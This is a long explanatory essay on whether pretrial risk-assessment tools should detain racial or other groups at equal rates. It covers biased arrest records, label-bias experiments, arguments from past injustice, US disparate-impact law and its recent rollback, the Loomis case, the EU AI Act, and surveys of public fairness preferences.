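The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that arrests are a poor guide to crime. In 2017, American police made arrests for only 46 percent of recorded violent offences and 18 percent of recorded property offences. Relative to population, they arrested black people at least twice as often as white people for every type of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in offending, but the gap in marijuana arrests probably does not, because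 black and white Americans use the drug at about the same rate.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and 15 percent of each group reoffend. Police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in A but only one third in B, so the recorded reoffending rates are 10 and 5 percent. A court that detained each group at its recorded rate would jail 100 people from A and 50 from B. With the same 150 places, parity would give each group 75, which is the right split for groups that reoffend at the same rate.

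The court needs scores that rank people correctly within each group if it is to detain the right people as well as the right number. The scores will do this if every offender within a group is equally likely to be caught. Recorded risk is then two thirds of real risk in A and one third in B, so a defendant with a real risk of 30 percent scores 20 percent in A and 10 percent in B. A single threshold of 20 percent detains that defendant only in A. If real risks are spread the same way in both groups, parity can correct this by setting the thresholds at 20 and 10 percent. But if police in B patrol one district and ignore another, offenders in the second district will have low scores. The extra people detained in B under parity would then come mainly from the patrolled district.

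Distorted records can also make parity look more harmful than it is. If the court releases the defendant who scores 20 percent in A and detains the one who scores 10 percent in B, the amount of real crime stays the same, but the expected number of arrests rises by 0.1, which an analyst would count as a harm. The estimate of a 9 percent rise in violent crime in Broward County is based on arrests, so it is too high if police there missed more of the violence committed by white defendants.

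The case for parity is weaker if the groups really differ. Suppose 18 percent of A and 12 percent of B reoffend, and police catch the same shares as before. The records now show 120 reoffenders in A and 40 in B. With 160 places, the court has three possible splits:

| Basis for the split | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|
| Real reoffending | 96 | 64 |
| Recorded reoffending | 120 | 40 |
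| Demographic parity | 80 | 80 |

Parity overcorrects and gives A 16 places too few, but using the uncorrected records gives A 24 too many. With policing this uneven, parity stays closer than the records to the right split until A's real rate is about 1.8 times B's.

### Adding errors on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied label bias by adding it to seven datasets covering reoffending, income, credit, medical images and other subjects. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, so a black defendant who had not reoffended, for example, might be labelled a reoffender. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times. They treat a positive classification as the favourable one and define the parity gap as the difference between the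 groups' shares of favourable predictions.

The table gives some of their results, in percentage points. The first three rows are for logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The last row is for a support vector classifier, which draws a boundary between the two outcomes.

| Data and groups | No added errors | 20 percent changed | 80 percent changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
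| Income, men and women | 18 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| German credit, older and younger applicants | 6 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| COMPAS, white and black defendants | 26 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| COMPAS, second model | 26 | 28 | 2 | 0 |

Heavy label bias widened the parity gap in every dataset except COMPAS. The other variables in the COMPAS records predict race poorly, so the models' predictions became too pessimistic for all defendants, not only for black defendants. With all the labels changed, the second model predicted that practically every defendant would reoffend, which produced perfect parity. An auditor who used the parity gap to detect bad records would therefore have approved the worst model in the table.

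The parity gap also changed little under milder errors. In the income data, changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap by only 2 points, but it cut the share of high-earning women whom the model recognized from 53 to 40 percent. The share for men stayed at 61 percent.

Ceccon and colleagues never required a model to satisfy parity, so their experiments do not test it as a remedy, but their figures suggest when it might work. If the original labels are correct, an ideal repair would reduce the gap in the income data from 25 points to 18, while parity would remove those 18 points too. In the credit data, an ideal repair would reduce the gap from 27 points to 6, so parity would come much closer to it, although the credit figures varied widely between runs. Equal rates are thus a better repair when the real difference is small compared with the error. For COMPAS,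 the labels treated as correct are records of reoffending, and the experiment cannot detect any bias already in them.

The researchers also removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Hardt and colleagues had warned that a model with little data on a group may select almost at random from it. Removing the whole group changed the parity gap by only a point or two in the first three rows of the table. The harm in the income data was greater than the gap suggests, since the share of high-earning women whom the model identified fell from 53 to 41 percent. But on the whole, wrong labels did much more harm than removing people from the data.

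### Repairing the records

Critics of parity can reply that a court with biased labels should correct the labels. If police catch two thirds of offenders in A and one third in B, dividing the 120 recorded reoffenders in A and the 40 in B by those fractions gives the true figures, 180 and 120. By the same division, a recorded risk of 20 percent in A and one of 10 percent in B both correspond to a real risk of 30 percent. The court can then apply one threshold to everyone's corrected risk. This removes the error and keeps the real difference between the groups, which parity would ignore.

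Such a correction requires knowing how many offenders the police miss. That takes a measure of offending from outside the police, such as a survey in which people report their own drug use. The missed share must also be roughly constant within each group, or researchers must know how it varies. A national survey would not help a court correct the scores of people from two neighbourhoods that police treat very differently.

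Another remedy, which Mayson considers the most direct, is to predict an outcome that policing distorts less. She cites Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who believe that arrests for violence reflect real differences in offending, but takes no position on whether they are right. Ceccon and colleagues also advise developers to compare several outcomes before choosing one. However, predicting a less distorted outcome does not necessarily bring the groups' rates closer together. Black Americans are arrested at about 1.7 times the rate of white Americans for a range of minor offences, but at about seven times the rate for murder and robbery.

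If neither remedy is available, Mayson would not use the data at all. She objects that adjusting a tool to produce equal rates, without knowing the real ones, replaces the records with an assumption that people prefer. A defender of parity can answer that using the raw records also involves a guess, that police miss the same share of offenders in every group. The better guess depends on the offence. The surveys support assuming equal rates for marijuana, but anyone who accepts Skeem and Lowenkamp's view should prefer the records for violence.

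### Accurate records of an unjust past

Even if members of A do reoffend more often, it might be wrong to act on that fact. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets out the objection known as *compounding injustice*. Past mistreatment can leave people poorer, less educated or more likely to get into trouble. A decision-maker who treats them worse for those reasons harms them again because of the first harm. This objection applies even to a perfectly accurate score.

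The chapter loosely links demographic parity to a broad view of equality of opportunity, on which people of similar ability and ambition should have similar prospects in life. One can argue that individual differences in ability and ambition cancel out across large social groups. Unequal average outcomes then point to unequal circumstances, and each group should receive an equal share of benefits and burdens. The chapter would apply this argument mainly to groups divided by an unjust history. The argument therefore supports equal detention rates for black and white defendants much better than for men and women, since it is hard to blame men's higher rate of reoffending on injustice against men. It offers little defence of parity in Berk and colleagues' example of harmless women in prison.

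Views also differ on who should pay to repair an injustice. On the broad view, taxpayers pay, for instance by funding better schools in poor areas. On a narrower view that the chapter also discusses, the institution making the decision pays, as when a university runs summer classes for students from weak schools. A court that equalizes detention rates places most of the burden on other people. Some are victims of additional crimes, and others are low-risk defendants from group B who go to jail to make the rates match. These defendants may have had no part in the original injustice, and some may have suffered injustices themselves.

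Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), argues for leniency towards black defendants without asking for equal rates. She relies on *relational equality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that people should be able to deal with one another as equals. This requires everyone to have certain basic capabilities, such as safety, health, education, free choice of work and participation in politics. Detention before trial damages these capabilities because it disrupts jobs and housing and makes it hard to vote. Detained defendants also plead guilty almost three times faster than others.

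Zhang argues that each detention does more damage in a neighbourhood where many residents are already in jail. Families there have fewer people to turn to for money, childcare or news of a job, and churches and local associations lose members. A tool that made errors at the same rate for both races would therefore still harm black communities more. She concludes that courts should lower black defendants' risk scores, even if the arrest records contained no bias. In her view, a court with perfect foresight should still release some black defendants who would go on to commit minor crimes.

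On public safety, Zhang points out that the law already protects some criminals for the sake of other values, for example by requiring search warrants. She adds that only 1 percent of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., committed a new violent offence. But that figure describes people whom judges chose to release, and the additional people released under a lenient tool would probably be riskier. Zhang accepts that leniency has a limit, because it defeats its purpose if crime makes a neighbourhood so unsafe that residents lose the same basic capabilities.

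In the terms of the court example, Zhang argues for a higher *c*, the harm of one detention measured in crimes prevented, for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such a difference could justify separate thresholds. But it would produce equal detention rates only by coincidence. In the court where 400 people in A and 100 in B have a 50 percent risk, raising *c* for group A from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves A's detention rate at 40 percent. Raising it above 0.5 reduces A's rate to zero, while B's remains at 10 percent. The argument from unequal harm supports treating the groups differently, but not equalising their rates in particular.

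### When decisions change people

Most fairness criteria treat a person's risk or skill as fixed. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) compares these criteria with economic models in which people respond to how others treat them. In a 1993 model by Coate and Loury, an employer who expects one group to lack a skill may refuse to hire its members whatever their test scores. The members then have no reason to acquire the skill, and the employer's low opinion of them becomes correct. This can happen even if the two groups start out identical.

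An example with invented numbers shows how parity might break the cycle. Only half of each group can learn a skill, and learning it costs 30 percent of the value of a job. A test passes 80 percent of skilled applicants and 20 percent of unskilled ones. The employer hires everyone in A who passes. Learning the skill raises the chance of a job by 60 percentage points for an applicant in A, so everyone in A who can learn it does, and the employer hires half the group. The employer hires nobody from B, so nobody in B learns the skill.

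Now suppose the employer must hire half of B as well, and that B is too small for this to affect hiring from A. Only 20 percent of B pass the test at first, so the employer also takes three eighths of those who fail. An unskilled applicant has a 50 percent chance of a job and a skilled one has an 87.5 percent chance. Learning the skill raises an applicant's chance by 37.5 points, which exceeds the cost of 30, so half of B learns it, and the employer can soon hire from both groups on the test alone.

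If learning the skill cost 40 instead, people in A would still learn it but people in B would not. The employer would have to keep hiring unskilled people from B and would keep its low opinion of the group. The same rule can end a self-fulfilling expectation or preserve it, depending on how much people still gain from learning the skill once the rule is in force.

Lending has a similar problem, which Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A loan helps a borrower who repays but damages the credit record of one who defaults. Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default takes away 150. A borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 60 percent chance loses 15. Parity therefore helps a group if it leads the lender to approve people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds, and harms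 it if the lender has to approve people whose chance is much lower.

In a simulation with the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, Liu and colleagues found that parity lowered black borrowers' average score if a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not if it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. At the higher cost, the lender approved fewer white applicants, so it needed to make fewer risky loans to black applicants to equalize the rates. The simulation covers a single round of lending, and equal rates over many rounds could have other effects. *Relative notions of fairness* similarly warns that imposing equality now may not lead to equality later.

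Detention can change later behaviour too. A 2018 study that Zhang cites followed defendants for two years and found more new arrests among those held for at least three days than among those released sooner, after adjusting for their original risk. Judges may have detained people for reasons missing from the records, so detention may not explain all of this difference.

If jail increases later offending, the effect of parity depends on how a court achieves it. If the court in the example kept all 500 places filled, it would spare A some of the long-term damage but impose similar damage on B. Total crime could then rise if jail affects low-risk people more. A court that equalized the rates only by releasing people would avoid that damage in both groups, but more crime would occur before trial.

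### Answering risk with support

Mayson believes that arguments over equal rates overlook the main problem, which is prediction itself. She compares prediction to a mirror, because any forecast based on an unequal past will show an unequal future. In her view, equalizing the results by race only distorts the reflection. Like Corbett-Davies and Goel, she warns that equalizing could leave black communities less safe if black defendants are in fact riskier.

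She also does not think abandoning risk tools would help, because judges would still make predictions, which she compares to replacing a precise mirror with a "cloudy" one. The Virginia records described earlier fit this view. The gap between the detention rates of black and white defendants was 12 percentage points in the tool's recommendations and 14 in the judges' actual decisions.

Mayson would instead change how courts respond to risk. She argues that a risk cannot justify coercion if no data can measure it without racial distortion. A court that stopped detaining people for such a risk would also equalize its detention rates, since every group's rate would be zero. Where the data are sound, she wants courts to offer support whenever possible and to use restraint less often.

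In the court example, suppose the 500 high-risk defendants are released with treatment or help finding work, and their risk falls from 50 to 25 percent. This prevents 125 expected crimes without jailing anyone. The single threshold prevents 250 but requires 500 detentions, so its total utility is 100 if *c* is 0.3. Support is therefore better, before counting its cost, and would do as well as detention if it reduced the risk only to 30 percent. If support had hardly any effect, the court would again have to choose between detention and release.

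If the usual response to a high-risk label were support, a defendant might want the label. Requiring equal rates with the same 500 places would then move help from 150 high-risk people in A to 150 low-risk people in B.

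## Equal rates in law, in deployed risk tools and in public opinion

None of the main American or European rules against discrimination requires a court to detain equal shares of two groups. American law comes closest with its doctrine of *disparate impact*, which lets people challenge a neutral-looking practice for its unequal results without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

### A gap that someone has to justify

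The disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for certain jobs. According to FindLaw's summary of the case, neither requirement was meant to measure ability to do a particular job, and both kept out more black employees than white ones. The Court ruled against the company although nobody had proved a discriminatory motive. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, according to de Kervor and Levine, two lawyers who defend it.

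A case can have three stages. The employees first show that a specific practice causes the unequal result. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. If the employer succeeds, the employees can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less unequal results, as HR Guide's *EEO* describes.

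If a court's risk tool had to pass the same test, a gap in detention rates alone would not make it fail. The court could defend the tool by showing that it predicts violence. That defence would fail if, for example, dropping one factor narrowed the gap without making the predictions worse. The doctrine therefore targets the part of a gap that a decision-maker could remove without giving up its legitimate aims. Parity requires removing the rest of the gap too, which forces a court with good scores to make mistakes.

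The *four-fifths rule* is a rough way for officials to decide which gaps in selection rates deserve attention. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In an example from HR Guide, 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of black applicants pass a test. The ratio is 30/50, or 60 percent, so the test does not meet the rule.

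The four-fifths rule covers employment, but the same calculation can be applied to bail by treating release as selection. The single threshold in the Broward County study detained 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants, so it released 60 percent and 82 percent. The ratio of the release rates is 73 percent, just under the rule's 80 percent.

Unlike demographic parity, the four-fifths rule can produce different results for the favourable and the unfavourable decision. A court that releases 98 percent of one group and 96 percent of another easily passes on release rates, but it detains the second group at twice the rate of the first.

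### What federal agencies have done since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, commits the federal government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and says it "all but requires" racial balancing. It told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing the regulations behind them.

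The most important change for criminal justice concerns Title VI, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces, courts and prisons. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, leaving only a ban on intentional discrimination. Private citizens already had no right to enforce the disparate impact regulations in court, because of the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval*. The Constitution offers them little help, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a racially unequal effect does not by itself violate the guarantee of equal protection.

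Other agencies followed:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) closes its pending disparate-impact charges |
| April 2026 | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau drops the "effects test" from its lending rules |
| June 2026 | The Transportation Department ends disparate-impact liability under Title VI |
| July 2026 | The Education Department rescinds its disparate-impact rule for schools |
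| July 2026 | The Office of Personnel Management removes the Uniform Guidelines from federal personnel rules |
| October 2026 | The EEOC votes to rescind guidance on applicants' criminal records |

De Kervor and Levine report the first two changes, and the Department of Transportation (2026) announced the third. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the law firm NT Lakis, and Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) report the others. The October vote is closely relevant to risk classification because an employer who rejects applicants with a record is making a crude prediction from the same arrests and convictions that a pretrial tool uses. The 2012 guidance had set out good practice for using these records in hiring.

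The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* says employers may use aptitude tests and criminal-background checks if these are reasonable or useful for the business. Plaintiffs must show that the practice directly caused the gap between groups, and must name an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap.

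The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that this opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts. Employees can still sue, and states including New York, California and Illinois have their own disparate-impact laws. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a disparate-impact verdict in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage*, a housing and lending case, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the lender's appeal. De Kervor and Levine think the justices may take up the constitutional question soon. For now, the doctrine still applies in employment and housing but has lost most of its force over federally funded courts and jails.

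The executive order is wrong to describe the doctrine as creating a near insurmountable presumption, because an employer with a useful test has a complete defense at the second stage. The argument about incentives is better. An employer can't be sure of winning, and a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, so the safest course may be to have no gap at all. Some firms will then make their numbers match in whatever way is easiest, as managers at Wells Fargo allegedly did. This is a drawback of the doctrine, but it comes from fear of litigation and can arise without any court ordering equal rates.

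### Separate thresholds and the law against them

Setting a separate threshold for each group achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. American law mostly forbids this when the groups are races, because it treats people differently on account of race, which lawyers call *disparate treatment*.

In employment, the U.S. Code (2011) explicitly prohibits adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before the ban, the Departments of Labor and Justice had reached opposite conclusions on whether officials could lawfully adjust scores within racial groups, according to National Academies Press' *Issues in Equity and Law*. Congress settled the dispute by enacting the ban in 1991, in the same act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Employees can therefore challenge unequal rates under the act, but employers may not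 adjust scores by group, which is the most accurate way to equalize those rates.

No such statute covers bail, but the Constitution does. A government body that classifies people by race must pass *strict scrutiny* by showing that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In its 2025 rule, the Justice Department argues that racial balancing to remove unintended gaps can hardly meet this standard. If a court jailed a white defendant at 10 percent risk and released a black defendant at 50 percent purely to match two rates, its decisions would be easy to challenge.

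In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had engaged in unlawful disparate treatment by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Court found that the city lacked a strong basis for believing that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Justice Scalia predicted in a separate opinion that disparate impact and equal protection would eventually come into open conflict.

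The ban changes the cost of equal rates considerably. Take the court with 500 places, 400 high-risk people in group A and 100 in group B, and suppose it must apply one rule to everybody, knowing only who is high-risk and who is low-risk. Its only way to narrow the gap is to treat the two risk bands more alike, by drawing lots. The expected numbers of reoffences are then:

| Requirement | Separate rules for A and B | One rule for everybody |
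|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 |
| Four-fifths rule, applied to release | 177 | 217 |
| Demographic parity | 210 | 300 |

With separate rules, the court passes the four-fifths test by detaining 333 people from A and 167 from B. This takes 67 exchanges, compared with 150 for full parity. With a single rule, the court has to detain two thirds of all high-risk people and a ninth of all low-risk people, which is worse than full parity with separate thresholds.

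A real court has more information than two risk bands, and it has other options. It could drop a factor that adds little to accuracy but differs greatly between the groups, which is the kind of alternative considered at the third stage of a disparate-impact case. The law is less settled on whether a public body may choose its factors in order to narrow a racial gap. Deciding contrary to a person's risk because of group membership is open to objection under both the critique of parity and American constitutional law, but the constitutional objection would apply even if the decision did no harm to safety.

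### Men, women and the Loomis case

Courts are more tolerant of distinctions by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS had rated him high risk, and the sentencing judge had mentioned the rating. Loomis argued, among other things, that the tool violated his right to due process by taking his sex into account.

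The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS took sex into account. Wisconsin's lawyers said that it compares each offender with a "norming" group of the same sex. They argued that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The court accepted that using sex made the tool more accurate and held that its use did not violate due process. It also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on sex. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, so the case does not settle whether separate norms for men and women would survive such a challenge. It also gives no support to separate norms for races.

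Accuracy is a good reason to use sex to *estimate* risk, but norming by sex can make scores less accurate. Ranking women only against women applies the percentile method to sex instead of race. If the norm group resembles the local population, this brings the two sexes close to parity regardless of their base rates, which may explain why COMPAS came so close to parity between them in Broward County.

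The closest a deployed tool comes to equal rates may be a by-product of how its makers built the scale. The Wisconsin court approved sex-based norms, reasoning that they avoid misjudging men and women, though a woman whose score overstates her risk has good reason to doubt that reasoning.

The court attached warnings to the use of COMPAS but did not require anyone to equalize how often it rates minority and other offenders as high risk. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the report they receive must mention studies questioning whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

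### The European rules and the tools in use

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows other police tools for assessing the risk of offending or reoffending but regulates them as "high-risk".

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity if they need it to find and correct bias. This permission is consistent with *Fairness Through Awareness*, which rejects "fairness through blindness".

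The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A developer could test for parity, equalized odds or calibration and argue that any of them was suitable. The requirement to look for errors in the data also covers label bias, which all three tests can miss. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

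American developers have mostly chosen a version of calibration. The PSA, the nine-factor pretrial tool, uses neither race nor sex and scores everyone on the same scale. In *The Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele and colleagues (2018) used more than 150,000 Kentucky cases to test how well its scores ranked defendants and whether a given score predicted failure equally well by race and by sex. The PSA ranked a random defendant who failed above a random one who did not about 65 percent of the time, which is useful but far from the perfect foresight of the constructed cases.

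In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp studied 34,794 federal offenders and the risk tool that probation officers use in supervising them. They found little evidence of bias in the test, because a given score meant essentially the same chance of a new arrest for black and white offenders. Black offenders scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on average, and criminal history accounted for about two thirds of that difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp treat this gap as separate from test bias, but say it could produce a disparate impact depending on how officials use the scores.

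A tool would fail validation studies of this kind if it gave the same score to people with different chances of rearrest, but not if it flagged more of one group than another. Neither of these two tools adjusts its scores to equalize rates.

### What people choose in experiments

Members of the public seem to judge differently. For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One hundred judged algorithms that predict crime, and another hundred judged algorithms that predict skin cancer.

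Each question showed ten imaginary people, marked by race and sex, with the true outcome for each and the predictions of two algorithms. The participant chose the algorithm that was more discriminatory and explained why. A program selected up to 20 questions per person from a pool of 9,262, each time choosing one whose answer would best distinguish between four ideas of fairness: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, and equal shares of mistakes among the people flagged.

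Asking people which of two algorithms is more discriminatory can show whether they care about parity or about mistakes among the people flagged. In an invented example, three of five black defendants and one of five white defendants reoffend. Both algorithms flag all four of them and one harmless person. The first flags a harmless black defendant, so it flags 80 percent of the black defendants and 20 percent of the white defendants. The second flags a harmless white defendant, so its rates are 60 and 40 percent. Someone who cares about parity will call the first more discriminatory. Someone who cares about mistakes among the people flagged will choose the second, because half of the white defendants it flags are harmless, compared with a quarter of the black defendants flagged by the first.

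Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to follow equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. They were wrong on both counts:

| Idea of fairness that matched a person's answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80 percent | 73 percent |
| Equal accuracy | 0 percent | 3 percent |
| Equal share of mistakes among people flagged | 2 percent | 0 percent |
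| Equal false negative rates | 4 percent | 0 percent |
| No clear match | 14 percent | 24 percent |

In the crime scenario, the result hardly varied with sex, education or age. Parity matched the views of 80 percent of liberals and 74 percent of conservatives, and of 82 percent of white participants and 72 percent of others. But 74 percent of the participants were liberal, compared with about a third of Americans, and two thirds were between 25 and 40, so the figures do not measure national opinion.

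People may have followed parity because they could count the flagged faces in each group at a glance, whereas an error rate takes some work to calculate. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 more people per scenario a menu with all the disparities already calculated. Parity still matched the responses of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer, although the paper reports a majority for both. Easier arithmetic may therefore matter in some settings, but samples of 20 are too small to measure how much.

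The larger limitation is that the two algorithms in every question were equally accurate overall, so participants could object to unequal predictions without accepting any more mistakes. A court often cannot do this when base rates differ between groups. One participant saw the difficulty and asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

In a separate survey, the same researchers did make people weigh equality against accuracy, offering them three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 99 percent of men and 89 percent of women, the least accurate was right for 86 percent of both, and the third fell in between. People gave more weight to overall accuracy when the stakes were high, as in cancer screening or decisions on jail time, than when the algorithm predicted flu symptoms or set bail amounts. But equality here meant equal accuracy, so we can't tell from the survey how many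 mistakes people would accept for equal detention rates.

Other experiments suggest that people's preferences depend on how researchers frame the choice. Saxena and colleagues, in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare* (2018), asked Americans to judge ways of dividing loan money between two applicants. One definition they considered was Dwork and colleagues' rule of treating similar people similarly. Srivastava and colleagues summarize the result as a preference for decisions in proportion to each person's merit, an idea close to calibration. Participants who looked at two individuals wanted to take account of the chance of repayment, while those who looked at ten people sorted by colour compared the numbers in each group.

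*Statistical Equity* (2020) compared parity with a rule that makes up for past disadvantage, again with Mechanical Turk workers. In two of four scenarios, people strongly preferred the compensating rule. In the other two, they did not prefer it overall, though many still chose it. Someone who wants to make up for past disadvantage may object that equal rates do too little, which is the opposite of Berk and colleagues' objection.

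Public opinion and the critique of parity therefore conflict over whether unequal predictions are evidence of discrimination. Most of Srivastava's participants thought they were, even when they could see who had reoffended, while the critics hold that one cannot tell without knowing the base rates. The two sides may be closer on the trade-off between equality and accuracy, since people gave more weight to accuracy when mistakes were serious.

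A legislature can use a survey to learn which gaps the public will notice and whether a tool is likely to seem legitimate. This is useful because judges and defendants may resist a tool they think is biased. But a survey cannot correct an arrest record. It also cannot show that a low-risk defendant from group B ought to go to jail so that two percentages match, since the majority who favour the rule would not serve the time. A better experiment would show people the court's actual options, with the number of crimes and the people jailed under each, and ask them to choose before they know which group they belong to.
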